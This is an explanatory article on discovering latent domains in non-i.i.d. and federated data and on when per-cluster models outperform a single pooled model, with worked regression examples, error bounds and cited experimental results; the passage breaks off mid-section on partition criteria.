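# Finding latent domains in non-i.i.d. data and training a separate model for each

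## Non-i.i.d. data and the failure of a single model

Most machine learning trains one model on one pool of data. The pool often comes from many users, devices or institutions, and a rule that holds for some of them can be wrong for others. Groups of data that follow different rules are called latent domains when nobody has recorded which data belongs to which group. One approach is to infer the groups from the data and train a separate model for each. Another is to keep a single model and give it enough data or context to handle all the groups. Which works better depends largely on how the sources differ.

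### Training on an average

A supervised model takes an input x, such as a photograph or the words typed so far, and returns an answer y, such as the animal in the picture or the next word. A loss function ℓ scores each answer: zero for a perfect one, more for a worse one. Training a model f means adjusting its parameters until the average loss over the n training examples is low:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

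Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The quantity that matters in use is the risk, the expected loss over the whole population, but nobody has data on the whole population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, therefore describes the empirical risk as a practical substitute.

The substitute works well if the data is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and afterwards, comes from the same probability distribution P(x, y). "Independent" means that knowing one example doesn't help predict the next. If both hold, a large sample resembles the population, and performance on a random held-out part of the data is a fair estimate of later performance.

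Both parts of the i.i.d. assumption fail easily. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, examined 10,209 images from 288 drone video sequences. Neighbouring frames are not independent because they show the same street in the same light. A random split therefore puts near-copies of the training images into the test set, and a model can score well by memorising backgrounds. Data also stops being identically distributed when it comes from several sources that produce it differently.

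Much of the research on data from differing sources comes from federated learning, in which a central server trains a model together with many clients, such as phones or hospitals, that each keep their own raw data. In federated averaging, the standard procedure, the server sends out the current model, each client trains it for a few steps on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes sampling the data in two stages, first choosing a client i and then drawing an example from that client's distribution P_i(x, y). The data is non-identical when P_i differs between clients.

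A domain is one such distribution, together with the data drawn from it. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, every example carries a domain label, such as the hospital that a tissue slide came from or the camera that took a wildlife photograph. A latent domain is a domain without such a label. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave a formal model in which each training data set comes from a single domain whose identity the learner never sees. I.i.d. data is then the special case in which the domain has no bearing on x or y. Clients and latent domains need not match one to one. In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025), C clients draw their data from K distributions, with K no larger than C, so many clients can share a domain.

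### How clients differ

The distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), which answer goes with it.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) but not in P(y|x). For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, but the label for each letter stays the same.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(y), while the examples within each label look the same. For example, kangaroos appear far more often in photographs from Australia than from elsewhere.

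Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input has different correct answers. For example, Americans in different regions use different words for the same soft drink.

Some of these differences harm a single model more than others. Under covariate shift, one rule from x to y is correct for everyone, and a flexible enough model can learn it from enough data. Label shift matters when inputs are ambiguous. For example, a blurred brown animal is more likely to be a kangaroo in Queensland than in Norway. Under concept shift, no single rule is correct for everyone.

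Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, start with the example of a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. After "I live in the state of", the right suggestion is the user's own state. A universal model, trained on all the data and used for every user, suggests the same state to everyone and is wrong for most of them. More data of the same kind will not fix this, because it only gives a better estimate of which state is most common.

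They also constructed an extreme case. Two clients have the same inputs, numbers on a line, and equally many examples. For one client, the right answer is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise; for the other, it is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise. For any number other than zero, a universal model's answer is right for one client and wrong for the other. Every possible model therefore has an average error of 50%, so training provides no basis for choosing one over another. A model for either client alone could reach zero error with a trivial rule.

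Results from image classifiers roughly match this arithmetic. Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, gave two groups of clients pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and randomly assigned names to the classes separately for each group. One model per true group reached 79.5% accuracy. A single model trained by federated averaging reached 40.8%, about half, which is roughly what we would expect if it recognised the pictures equally well but could follow only one group's naming for each. Covariate shift, in which three groups used the same broad classes but saw different members of them, did far less harm. The single model reached 94.3% and the separate models 97.9%.

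Brännvall's most dramatic result came under label shift, with each group holding its own classes. The single model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 17.2% as the number of groups rose from two to ten. With ten groups, each group holds only one class, so a separate model gets everything right by always giving the same answer. The single model's drop seems to come from averaging models trained on one class each, rather than from a limit on what one model can learn. The pooled data is ordinary CIFAR-10, and in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) centrally trained a single network on it to about 85% accuracy.

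Concept shift also depends on the model's inputs, and a single model fails under it when those inputs don't distinguish between clients. If a keyboard also took the user's location as input, one model could suggest the right state for everybody. Brännvall tried something similar in the experiment with two sets of names. A single network that also received 32 numbers summarising each client's data reached 80.8%, slightly more than the separate models.

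### What a good average can hide

Training minimizes the average loss, so errors on a small group of clients have little effect on it. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for 90% of clients and 55% accurate for the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91%. A model that is 90% accurate for every client would rank lower on average accuracy, even though it works well for all of them.

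Gaps of this size occur in practice. In one *WILDS* task, a model that predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each reviewer supplies a limited number of reviews. In another task, detecting toxic comments, average accuracy was 92.2%, but when comments were grouped by the demographic identities they mention, accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how results spread across clients as well as the mean.

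Poor performance on a group does not by itself justify a separate model, which can resolve a conflict between groups but can do little about noisy data. The benchmark paper also examines records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon really had one. Performance differed widely by race and location. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not shrink the disparities, and the paper suggests that the data for those groups may be noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

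### Whose data is in the test

A reported accuracy also depends on who supplied the test data, and people often run three situations together.

The easiest case is new data from a known client, such as another message from a Texan whose earlier messages were in the training set. A system with a separate model for each cluster of clients can look up the cluster it has already assigned her to.

A held-out client from a known domain might be a Texan who contributed no training data, although other Texans did. A suitable model exists for this client, but the system needs a routing rule to select it.

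A client may also come from a domain that no model was trained on, such as the first user to type in a language absent from the training data. No per-cluster model fits this client, so better routing won't help. Garg and colleagues point out that an algorithm can't be expected to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like it. They are more hopeful about a road-sign classifier that learns from several American states and then has to work in another. If the states are draws from a common population, features that predict well in all the training states have a fair chance of carrying over.

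Yuan and colleagues split their data three ways to compare known clients with held-out ones. They set aside some clients entirely, for example 20%, then set aside some of each remaining client's data, and trained on the rest. Across six image and text tasks, federated models scored 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower on held-out clients than on fresh data from known clients. The held-out clients came from the same population as the others, so this is mostly a test of known domains. The gap also depends on how the experimenter creates clients. It was clear when each client was a real writer of digits, but almost absent when the same images were divided among artificial clients by label.

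Accuracy can fall much further on new domains. In the tumour-detection task of *WILDS*, accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Part of that difference could come from harder slides at the new hospital. A wheat-detection task controls for this by keeping the test images fixed. Accuracy was 49.6% without any training data from the test regions and 63.3% with some. The *WILDS* datasets were chosen for their large drops, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical case. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in research on wearable motion sensors, where difficulty increases from tests on the same people, to new people and new devices, to entirely different datasets. It cites accuracy losses of up to 42.4% when conditions differ.

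### Embeddings and clusters

Finding latent domains requires a way to compare examples or clients. Comparing raw pixels or letters works poorly, since two photographs of the same field can differ in almost every pixel. A trained network can instead represent each example or client as an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Similar items tend to get nearby vectors. Patil and colleagues used a network trained on unlabeled images to compute embeddings of wheat-field photographs. Groups of nearby vectors closely matched the regions where the photographs were taken, although the method received no location information.

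Clustering divides items into groups by closeness, without using predefined labels. The best-known method, k-means, chooses k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. For example, *AutoAdapt* (2026) embedded the instructions in a language model's training data, ran k-means with k = 17, and trained a small add-on to the model for each group. Topic modelling, a different method, gave 107 groups on the same data, which the researchers also merged into 24. Clustering always returns groups, so showing that they are useful domains takes further evidence.

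### Two routes to a partition

A partition divides the examples, or the clients, into k groups that do not overlap. One way to form a partition is to describe each client by its embeddings, trained model weights or metadata, and group similar clients together. The alternative is to keep k candidate models and alternate between assigning each client to the model with the lowest loss on its data and retraining each model on its assigned clients. Ben Ali, El-Rifai and colleagues (2025), in *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning*, found both methods in wide use, though applied papers overwhelmingly group clients by metadata such as summary statistics of their data.

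Grouping data by similarity may find the wrong groups. Mansour and colleagues imagine a face-recognition task in which the useful groups are skin colours, but grouping the photographs by overall resemblance might instead separate indoor from outdoor backgrounds. Under pure concept shift, the inputs of all clients look alike, so grouping by inputs alone cannot separate the clients.

Something similar happens with radio antennas. Isaksson, Cöster and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks*, trained models for simulated base stations to choose a phone's best beam from a measurement of its signal. Two phones at the same distance, one in front of the antenna and one behind it, produce identical measurements, and across base stations the same measurement can correspond to different best beams. Even so, comparing the stations' inputs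 helped somewhat. Their best method started with groups based on inputs, then reassigned stations using a softened version of the lowest-loss rule. It beat a standard method based on lowest loss alone by 4.8 percentage points.

Grouping clients by fit requires correct answers from each client, because without them there is no loss to compare. It also requires reasonable starting models. Ben Ali and colleagues note that poor ones can leave some groups empty.

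On either route, there are too many possible partitions to try them all. A hundred clients can form two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, so the question is whether a cleverer method can always find the best one. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the candidates. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all. Whether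 such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. If P and NP differ, as most specialists believe, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard problem exactly on every input. Fast algorithms may still come close to the best answer, or find it on the inputs that arise in practice.

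## What separate models can gain and what they cost

Separate models remove conflicts between groups, but each one learns from less data. Which effect is larger depends on how much the groups differ, how noisy the data is, and how much there is. In simple cases, we can calculate the answer exactly.

### Four users and one line

Suppose four users each supply the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2. For Ana and Ben the right answer is y = x, and for Carla and Dan it is y = −x. The model is a line through the origin, y = wx, and the loss is the mean squared error. The squared inputs average 2.5, so the loss is 2.5(1 − w)² for Ana and Ben and 2.5(1 + w)² for Carla and Dan. The average over all four users is

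$$2.5\,(1+w^2)$$

which is lowest at w = 0. The best universal model therefore answers 0 to every input and has a loss of 2.5.

Two models do much better than one if the right users share them. A line with slope 1 for Ana and Ben and a line with slope −1 for Carla and Dan give a loss of zero. But if Ana shares a model with Carla, and Ben with Dan, the users in each pair need opposite slopes. Both models then get slope 0, and the loss is still 2.5. Only one of the three ways to form two pairs helps. Giving Ana her own model and the other three a shared one lowers the loss only to 1.67.

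A lower training loss is poor evidence that a partition is useful. Partitioning the data can't make the best achievable training loss worse, because every group could still use the same universal model. With noisy data, even a random partition usually lowers the loss, because each model can fit the noise in its own group.

### Where splitting breaks even

The four users' data has no noise, so a single example is enough to learn a slope, and splitting the data does no harm. Splitting can hurt in a linear regression with p inputs and noise of variance s². Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised to mean zero and variance one, and half of the N examples come from each of two groups. The true coefficients are b + d for one group and b − d for the other, where b and d are lists of p numbers. So b is the average of the two groups' coefficients, and d is half the difference between them.

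If a model's coefficients are off by a vector e, its mean squared error rises by |e|², the sum of the squared entries of e. The noise adds s² to every model's error, so we can ignore it in the comparison.

A universal model settles near b, which is off by d for both groups. It also has some estimation error, because fitting p coefficients to N noisy examples adds about s²p/N. Separate models have no conflict to average over, but each has only N/2 examples, which doubles the estimation error:

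$$\text{pooling} \approx |d|^2 + \frac{s^2p}{N}, \qquad \text{splitting} \approx \frac{2s^2p}{N}$$

Splitting is better when |d|² exceeds about s²p/N. With 20 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, the threshold is 0.02, which the groups reach with a small difference of about 0.06 in each coefficient. Ten times as much data would lower the threshold to 0.002, because more data reduces the estimation error but does not change the conflict between the groups.

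The approximation is accurate if each group has many more examples than the model has coefficients. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) derives the exact estimation error for normally distributed inputs, which is s²p/(n − p − 1) for a model trained on n examples. In the case above, with 500 examples per group, the exact error is 0.042 and the approximation gives 0.040. With only 30 examples, the exact error is 2.2 and the approximation gives 0.67, so splitting the data into many small clusters increases the error much more than the approximation predicts.

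Donahue and Kleinberg also studied clients whose true values scatter around a common average without forming groups. If all clients have the same number of examples, they break even when that number equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the true values, regardless of how many clients there are. In their example, each client estimates its own mean, the noise variance is 10 and the true means have a variance of 1, so clients break even at 10 examples each. With 5 examples each, three clients have an expected error of 2.0 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 each, their expected error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together.

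In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found a similar threshold for a broader class of models, those whose losses are smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear regression usually qualifies, but neural networks do not. They measured heterogeneity by R², the average squared distance between each client's best parameters and the overall average. With C clients and N examples in all, a single model is best if R² is below the order of C/N, and a separate model for every client is best if R² is above it. "Best" here means that no method has a better worst-case error, apart from constant factors. A developer can use this result without knowing R² by training both ways and comparing the test errors.

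The worst case applies to clients with no group structure. If clients fall into a few groups, per-cluster models can have much lower error than either a universal model or a separate model for each client. Suppose that 100 clients with 100 examples each belong to two equal groups, with |d|² = 0.1 and the same 20 inputs and noise as before. A universal model has an excess error of about 0.10, and separate client models have about 0.25. Two per-cluster models have about 0.004 if the clients are grouped correctly.

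Unequal group sizes complicate this a little. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026), a paper on clustering clients, shows that a cluster's share of the data governs how fast its model converges. Suppose one of the two groups in the regression supplies only 100 of the 1,000 examples. The universal model is then close to the majority's rule, with a conflict error of 3.24|d|² for the minority and 0.04|d|² for the majority. By the approximate formula, both groups break even at |d|² ≈ 0.056, but the choice of model affects the minority's error much more. At |d|² = 0.1, separate models cut the minority's excess error from about 0.35 to 0.25, and the majority's only from about 0.025 to 0.023.

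### Blending the models

Pooling and splitting are not the only options. In the regression with two equal groups, we could fit two separate models and then pull each of them part of the way towards their average. The best amount of pull gives an excess error of

$$\frac{s^2p}{N} + \frac{|d|^2\cdot s^2p/N}{|d|^2 + s^2p/N}$$

which is lower than for either pure strategy. The advantage is largest at the break-even point, where pooling and splitting both cost 0.04 and the blend costs 0.03. If the groups are very different, the best blend is almost the same as splitting.

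Donahue and Kleinberg proved a similar result for individual clients. With the right weight, a mixture of a client's own model and the pooled model always has a lower expected error than the client's own model alone. Finding that weight requires estimating the noise and the spread between clients.

*SP-CACW* (2026) instead trains a model for one client and chooses how much weight to give each other client. In a case with two clean clusters, its error bound improves on the bounds for training on the client's data alone, for a single pooled model and for a federated clustering method. The clustering method's bound has an extra term, which can dominate when the clusters differ by about as much as the noise and the client's own cluster is large. It is then hard to tell which cluster a client belongs to, so assigning each client to just one is risky.

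### Sending clients to the wrong model

Separate models also need a rule for routing each client to a model, and routing mistakes can add a lot of error. Suppose there is so much data that both regression models are almost perfect. If a client from the first group gets the second group's model, the coefficients are off by 2d and the excess error is 4|d|². The universal model's excess error is |d|². If a fraction r of clients go to the wrong model, separate models have an average excess error of 4r|d|², so they do worse than the universal model once r exceeds one quarter. Choosing a model by coin flip gives an average excess error of 2|d|², twice that of the universal model.

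With less data, there is less room for mistakes. Adding the estimation errors to both sides changes the condition for splitting to

$$r < \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{s^2p/N}{|d|^2}\right)$$

If |d|² is twice the break-even value, separate models can afford to misroute only one client in eight.

The threshold of one quarter is specific to two equal groups and squared error, which weights large errors heavily. With many equal groups and misrouted clients spread evenly among them, the threshold approaches one half. It is also one half in the example from Mansour and colleagues, where two clients have opposite labels, because a universal model is wrong half the time and a perfect pair of models is wrong only for misrouted clients.

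Soft routing reduces the risk by averaging the two models' predictions, weighted by the probability that the client belongs to each group. If a client belongs to the first group with known probability 1 − r, this lowers the expected excess error from 4r|d|² to 4r(1 − r)|d|². That never exceeds |d|², even if the routing rule gives no information about which group is right. However, the probabilities have to be accurate, because a rule that puts almost all the weight on the wrong group does about as much damage as choosing the wrong model outright.

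### Why one function may be enough

The main objection to separate models is that a universal model can identify the domain itself and apply the right rule, provided the input reveals which domain it comes from. The best predictor is then still a single function of the input, and a large enough model with enough data can learn it.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diagnosing a disease from magnetic resonance images. Scanners of different brands produce slightly different images, but telling the classifier the brand adds nothing if it can already recognise the brand from the image. For example, the edge of the image may reveal the brand, while the disease shows up in the middle.

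For squared error, we can say exactly how much the label adds. Write f_j(x) for the correct prediction in domain j. The best prediction from x alone is the average of these, weighted by how likely each domain is given x:

$$F(x) = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, f_j(x)$$

If x reveals the domain, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so F(x) is the right domain's prediction. Otherwise, the loss from not knowing the domain is the variance of f_j(x) over the domains that are still possible, averaged over all inputs. For the four users, the correct output for input 2 is 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the variance is 4. The average over the four inputs is 2.5, which is the universal line's entire loss, so no curve could do better. In the regression, if both groups have the same distribution of inputs, the same calculation gives |d|², the conflict error from before.

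With a small change to the example, one model can fit everyone's data. Suppose Ana and Ben only ever have the inputs 1 and 2, and Carla and Dan only −1 and −2. The best line through the origin still has slope 0 and a loss of 2.5, and two lines still reduce the loss to zero. But the single function y = |x| now fits all the data, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute it. Splitting helps here only because a straight line is too simple. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) note more generally in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that if the inputs of different domains never overlap, one rule can be the best for all of them.

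Even if a single input doesn't reveal its domain, a set of inputs from the same client may. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, studied blood tests that measure properties of individual cells. Experts pick out the cells of a certain type by looking at a plot of all the patient's cells, and they draw the boundary differently for each patient. A universal model can also adjust the boundary for each patient if it receives all the patient's cells as a second input. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the distribution of a client's inputs determines the right rule, one function of the input and that distribution achieves the lowest possible risk in every domain. This doesn't help our original four users, who all have the same inputs. A model would need their identities or some correct answers to tell them apart.

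Müller and colleagues derived two conditions that must both hold before extra inputs from the same source can improve predictions. The domain must provide information about the answer that the input lacks, which rules out pure covariate shift. The extra inputs must also provide information about the domain that the single input lacks. Developers can check both conditions by training a few ordinary models and comparing their accuracy. PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, met neither condition. One picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, and knowing the style did not help to name the object. In OfficeHome, another image collection, extra pictures helped to identify the domain, but even the true domain label didn't improve the classifier.

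### What separate models still offer

The objection concerns what a universal model could achieve with unlimited capacity, data and training. It leaves three ways for separate models to gain.

A client's identity can carry information that the input lacks, as with the four users. A universal model can use such information too. For example, a keyboard's model could take the user's location as an input. A set of per-cluster models with a routing rule is a single function of the input and the cluster, so this gain comes from the extra information, and splitting is just a convenient way to use it.

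Limited capacity is a second reason. A phone may have room for a small model that suits its user's cluster, but not for a large one that suits everybody. In *Fed-BAC* (2026), doubling the width of a federated model raised its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points to 65.0%, about the same as an existing clustering method with smaller models (65.3%). Capacity evidently accounted for some of the gap between the standard model and the clustered ones. The paper still concludes that width cannot replace clustering, because its own method, which combines a shared model with cluster-specific parts, did better than both the wider model and the existing clustering method.

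Groups can also interfere with each other during training, even if one model could in principle serve them all. *Latent Domain Learning with Dynamic Residual Adapters* (Deecke, Hospedales and Bilen, 2020) compared nine networks, each trained on one image collection, with a single network trained on all nine. Accuracy on house numbers, which made up 41% of the data, was only half a percentage point lower in the joint network. Accuracy on pictures of human actions, under 2% of the data, fell from 73.0% to 58.3%. These collections look very different, so an ideal joint model should usually be able to infer a picture's domain and lose little accuracy. A deeper joint network recovered only a small part of the loss.

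A developer can also address interference by training a single model with a different objective. Dwork and colleagues describe a choice between two models: one is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the other makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training favours the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. Minimising the error in the worst domain would favour the first. That requires knowing which data belongs to which domain, so finding latent domains can be useful even to a developer who wants only one model.

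### A bound for clustered clients

Mansour and colleagues proved a bound on the error of per-cluster models that also applies outside linear regression. Suppose C clients have N examples in all, n_c of them from client c, and each client uses one of k models. Let h_g(c) be the model of client c's cluster, and L_c(h) the expected loss of a model h on that client's data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constant factors, it is:

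$$\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{N}\Big(L_c(h_{g(c)})-\min_h L_c(h)\Big)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C\log(k/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,v}{N}\log\frac{N}{v}}+\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\,\mathrm{disc}(c)$$

The left side is the average excess loss, which is how much higher the loss of each client's model is than that of the best possible model for that client. Clients with more data get more weight in the average.

The first term on the right accounts for choosing which clients share a model. There are k^C ways to assign C clients to k models, and with so many, some will fit the training data well by luck. The logarithm of k^C is C log k, so the term is small if the average client has many more examples than log k. With the paper's constants, four models, 100 examples per client and 95% confidence, the term is 0.45, nearly half the whole scale. With 10,000 examples per client, it is 0.045. The number of models has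 little effect on the term. Using 400 models instead of four would raise the 0.45 only to 0.62.

The second term is the penalty for training k models instead of one. The pseudo-dimension v measures how many different patterns the model class can fit, and for linear models it is roughly the number of coefficients. The term is small if the average cluster has many more than v examples, and it plays the same role as 2s²p/N in the regression. Mansour and colleagues point out that a typical keyboard user supplies a few hundred examples, whereas the pseudo-dimension of a keyboard model is in the millions. By this measure, one user's data is far too little to train a model, but a cluster of many thousands of users may have enough.

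The third term is the remaining conflict within clusters. The discrepancy disc(c) is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the loss on client c's data and the loss on its cluster's pooled data. It is zero if all clients in the cluster have the same distribution. This term corresponds to |d|² in the regression. The formula describes a universal model at k = 1 and a separate model for each client at k = C. In between, with a good partition, a larger k reduces this conflict but increases estimation error.

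The bound is too loose for choosing k. It is only an upper bound, so a smaller value for one k does not prove that k is better. The discrepancy can also exaggerate the conflict between clients. Under covariate shift, one rule is right for every client, but a bad model may fail on inputs that only some clients have, which makes the discrepancy large. The researchers suggest trying several values of k and using held-out examples to pick the best for each client.

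The guarantee is also an average over the clients that took part in training, so a small cluster could do badly without affecting it much. It doesn't cover held-out clients or routing mistakes, and it doesn't ensure that a good partition can be found. The first two terms limit the gap between training loss and expected loss for every possible set of k models, including the useless pairing of Ana with Carla. HypCluster, the paper's clustering algorithm, may stop at a partition that isn't the best.

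## What counts as a good partition

An algorithm that searches for latent domains needs a score for comparing partitions. The obvious score is the training loss of the per-cluster models. Write g(i) for the group of example i, and f₁, …, f_k for the models. The task is to choose the groups and the models together so that the total loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_{g,\,f_1,\dots,f_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{g(i)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

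A partition of clients must put all of a client's examples in the same group. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) defines client clustering in much this way, but also allows a client to have fractional weights in several groups.

The score is incomplete, because a partition can reach the lowest possible loss and still be useless on new data.

### Splitting on the label

If the algorithm may assign each example to a group separately, it can reach zero training loss on any task with two labels, 0 and 1. It puts every example labelled 0 in one group and every example labelled 1 in the other, and each group's model ignores its input and always outputs that group's label. This works even if the labels are coin flips, which no model can predict.

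Splitting the data by label fails when a new example arrives without a label. A routing rule then has to choose between the model that always answers 0 and the model that always answers 1, which is the original classification task. The system's accuracy therefore equals the routing rule's accuracy as a classifier.

The same problem is less obvious when the answers are numerical. Suppose y is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best constant answer is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 1/12. If we split the range of y into k equal intervals and give each a model that always returns the midpoint, the error falls to 1/(12k²). With ten groups, the training loss is 99% lower, even though no model uses its input.

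An algorithm can arrive at such a split by accident. If one model happens to predict 0 more often than the others, it fits the examples labelled 0 best, so the algorithm assigns those examples to it. Retraining on them makes the model predict 0 even more often.

### Partitions that work at test time

One remedy is to allow only partitions that a routing rule can reproduce for new data. An example's group may depend on its input, or on side information such as time, place or device, but not on its label. A developer can check a partition by scoring the whole system, including the routing, on held-out examples.

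The other remedy is to assign whole clients. A client with both labels can't be divided between the two constant models, so neither fits all its data. There are also far fewer partitions to choose from. A hundred clients with 100 examples each can be assigned to two models in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, whereas their 10,000 examples could be assigned individually in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. In the bound by Mansour and colleagues, the term for choosing groups would no longer shrink with more data if every example counted as its own client.

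Assigning whole clients doesn't help if each client has only one label, because grouping the clients is then the same as splitting on the label. Held-out clients also need to be routed to a model, which may require some labelled data from them. In one of Brännvall's experiments, some clients labelled handwritten digits as odd or even, and others labelled similar digits as below or above five. A new client's unlabelled digits would look the same under either labelling. Fenoglio and colleagues accept that their method, which routes new clients by their inputs, cannot handle this case.

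Routing can reverse the ranking of methods. When Fenoglio and colleagues gave each test client its correct cluster, FedDrift, an existing clustering method, averaged 91.1% on handwritten digits, against 80.9% for a single federated model. When the system had to infer the cluster, FedDrift averaged 65.1% and the single model 85.6%. The single model's score also changed between the two tests, so scores are comparable only within each test.

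### Domains that are not just categories

Clustering data by similarity can separate it by class label, even when the algorithm doesn't use the labels. Photographs of bicycles usually look more like each other than like photographs of people, so k-means tends to put bicycles in one group and people in another. Hoffman, Kulis and colleagues used the labels to prevent this in *Discovering Latent Domains for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (2012).

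Suppose there are K object categories and S domains. Their method forms K × S small clusters, each containing images of a single category. It then combines the small clusters into S domains, each with exactly one small cluster from every category. A group containing only bicycles is therefore impossible. Subject to these constraints, the method minimises

$$\sum_i |x_i-\mu_{a(i)}|^2+\sum_j|\mu_j-m_{b(j)}|^2$$

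Here μ_a(i) is the centre of the small cluster that contains image i, and m_b(j) is the centre of the domain that contains small cluster j. The first sum keeps similar images together, and the second keeps similar small clusters together.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known domains using Office, a collection of object photographs in 31 categories from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They added a blurred copy of the webcam images and a rotated, mirrored copy of the Amazon images, then mixed the five sources in pairs and hid the source labels. Their method clearly beat k-means and a second clustering method on seven of the ten pairs. It could not separate the Amazon images from their rotated copies, which were almost the same in the features it used.

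They then tested whether domains improve classification on a new image collection. For each domain, they learned a separate rule for comparing its images with those of the new collection. A classifier estimated, from the image alone, the probability that it belonged to each domain, and these probabilities were used to weight the domains' answers. When the true sources were given, this method beat a simple nearest-neighbour classifier by 5.45 percentage points on average, compared with 3.27 for a single comparison rule.

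With domains discovered in web search results, the best accuracy was 44%, compared with about 40% for the single rule. This is weak evidence because the researchers had no time to tune a parameter separately and instead reported test-set results for a range of its values.

Gong, Grauman and Sha, in *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation* (2013), proposed two criteria for good domains. The first is maximum distinctiveness, which means that the input distributions of the domains should differ as much as possible. A function φ turns each image into a long list of features, and the score adds up the squared distances between the domains' average features:

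$$\sum_{a\neq b}\Big|\frac{1}{M_a}\sum_{i\in a}\varphi(x_i)-\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{i\in b}\varphi(x_i)\Big|^2$$

M_a is the number of images in domain a. The researchers chose φ so that two distributions have the same average value of φ only if they are identical. To avoid splitting by category, they required each domain to have nearly the same category proportions as the whole data set. Maximising the score exactly is NP-hard, so they let images belong partly to several domains during the search. Even that version is hard in general, but existing solvers found satisfactory answers.

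The second criterion, maximum learnability, determines the number of domains. Distinctiveness cannot be used for this because its score keeps rising as the domains get smaller. For each possible number of domains, Gong and colleagues trained classifiers within each domain, measured their accuracy by cross-validation, and averaged it with more weight on larger domains. They chose the number with the highest average. Too many domains lower the average because each classifier gets too little data.

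The experiments tested the method on ten object categories from four image collections and on videos of five actions filmed by five cameras. The table shows accuracy on new collections or cameras. In the last two columns, the system used only the domain whose inputs most resembled the test data.

| Training data | Test data | All data pooled | Domains from constrained clustering | Domains from distinctiveness |
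|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Caltech-256 | SLR, webcam | 41.7% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| SLR, webcam | Amazon, Caltech-256 | 35.8% | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Caltech-256, SLR, webcam | Amazon | 41.0% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| Cameras 0, 1 | Cameras 2, 3, 4 | 45.1% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Cameras 2, 3, 4 | Cameras 0, 1 | 47.8% | 45.2% | 50.3% |

The distinctive domains beat pooling in four of five cases, by 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points. The domains from Hoffman and colleagues' earlier method did worse than pooling every time, so even a partition that avoids the label split can hurt performance. Routing also mattered, since combining the classifiers from all the distinctive domains, instead of choosing the nearest domain, lowered the last result from 50.3% to 40.5%.

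Distinctiveness compares only inputs, so the correct partition of the four users with identical inputs would score zero. Requiring equal category proportions rules out real domains that differ in how often each category occurs.

### Whether label frequencies should separate clients

In *FedRC*, Guo, Tang and Lin (2024) argue that clients need separate models only under concept shift, when the same input has different labels on different clients. If clients differ only in their inputs or in how often each label occurs, one decision boundary can serve them all, and a shared model learns it from more data. Yet when they ran four existing clustering methods on clients that differed in all three ways, none cleanly separated the clients with conflicting labels, and three tended to group data by label instead.

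Their own method maximises a score that discounts answers that are common within a cluster:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\ln\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{cj}\,\frac{P_j(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_j(y_i)}\Big)$$

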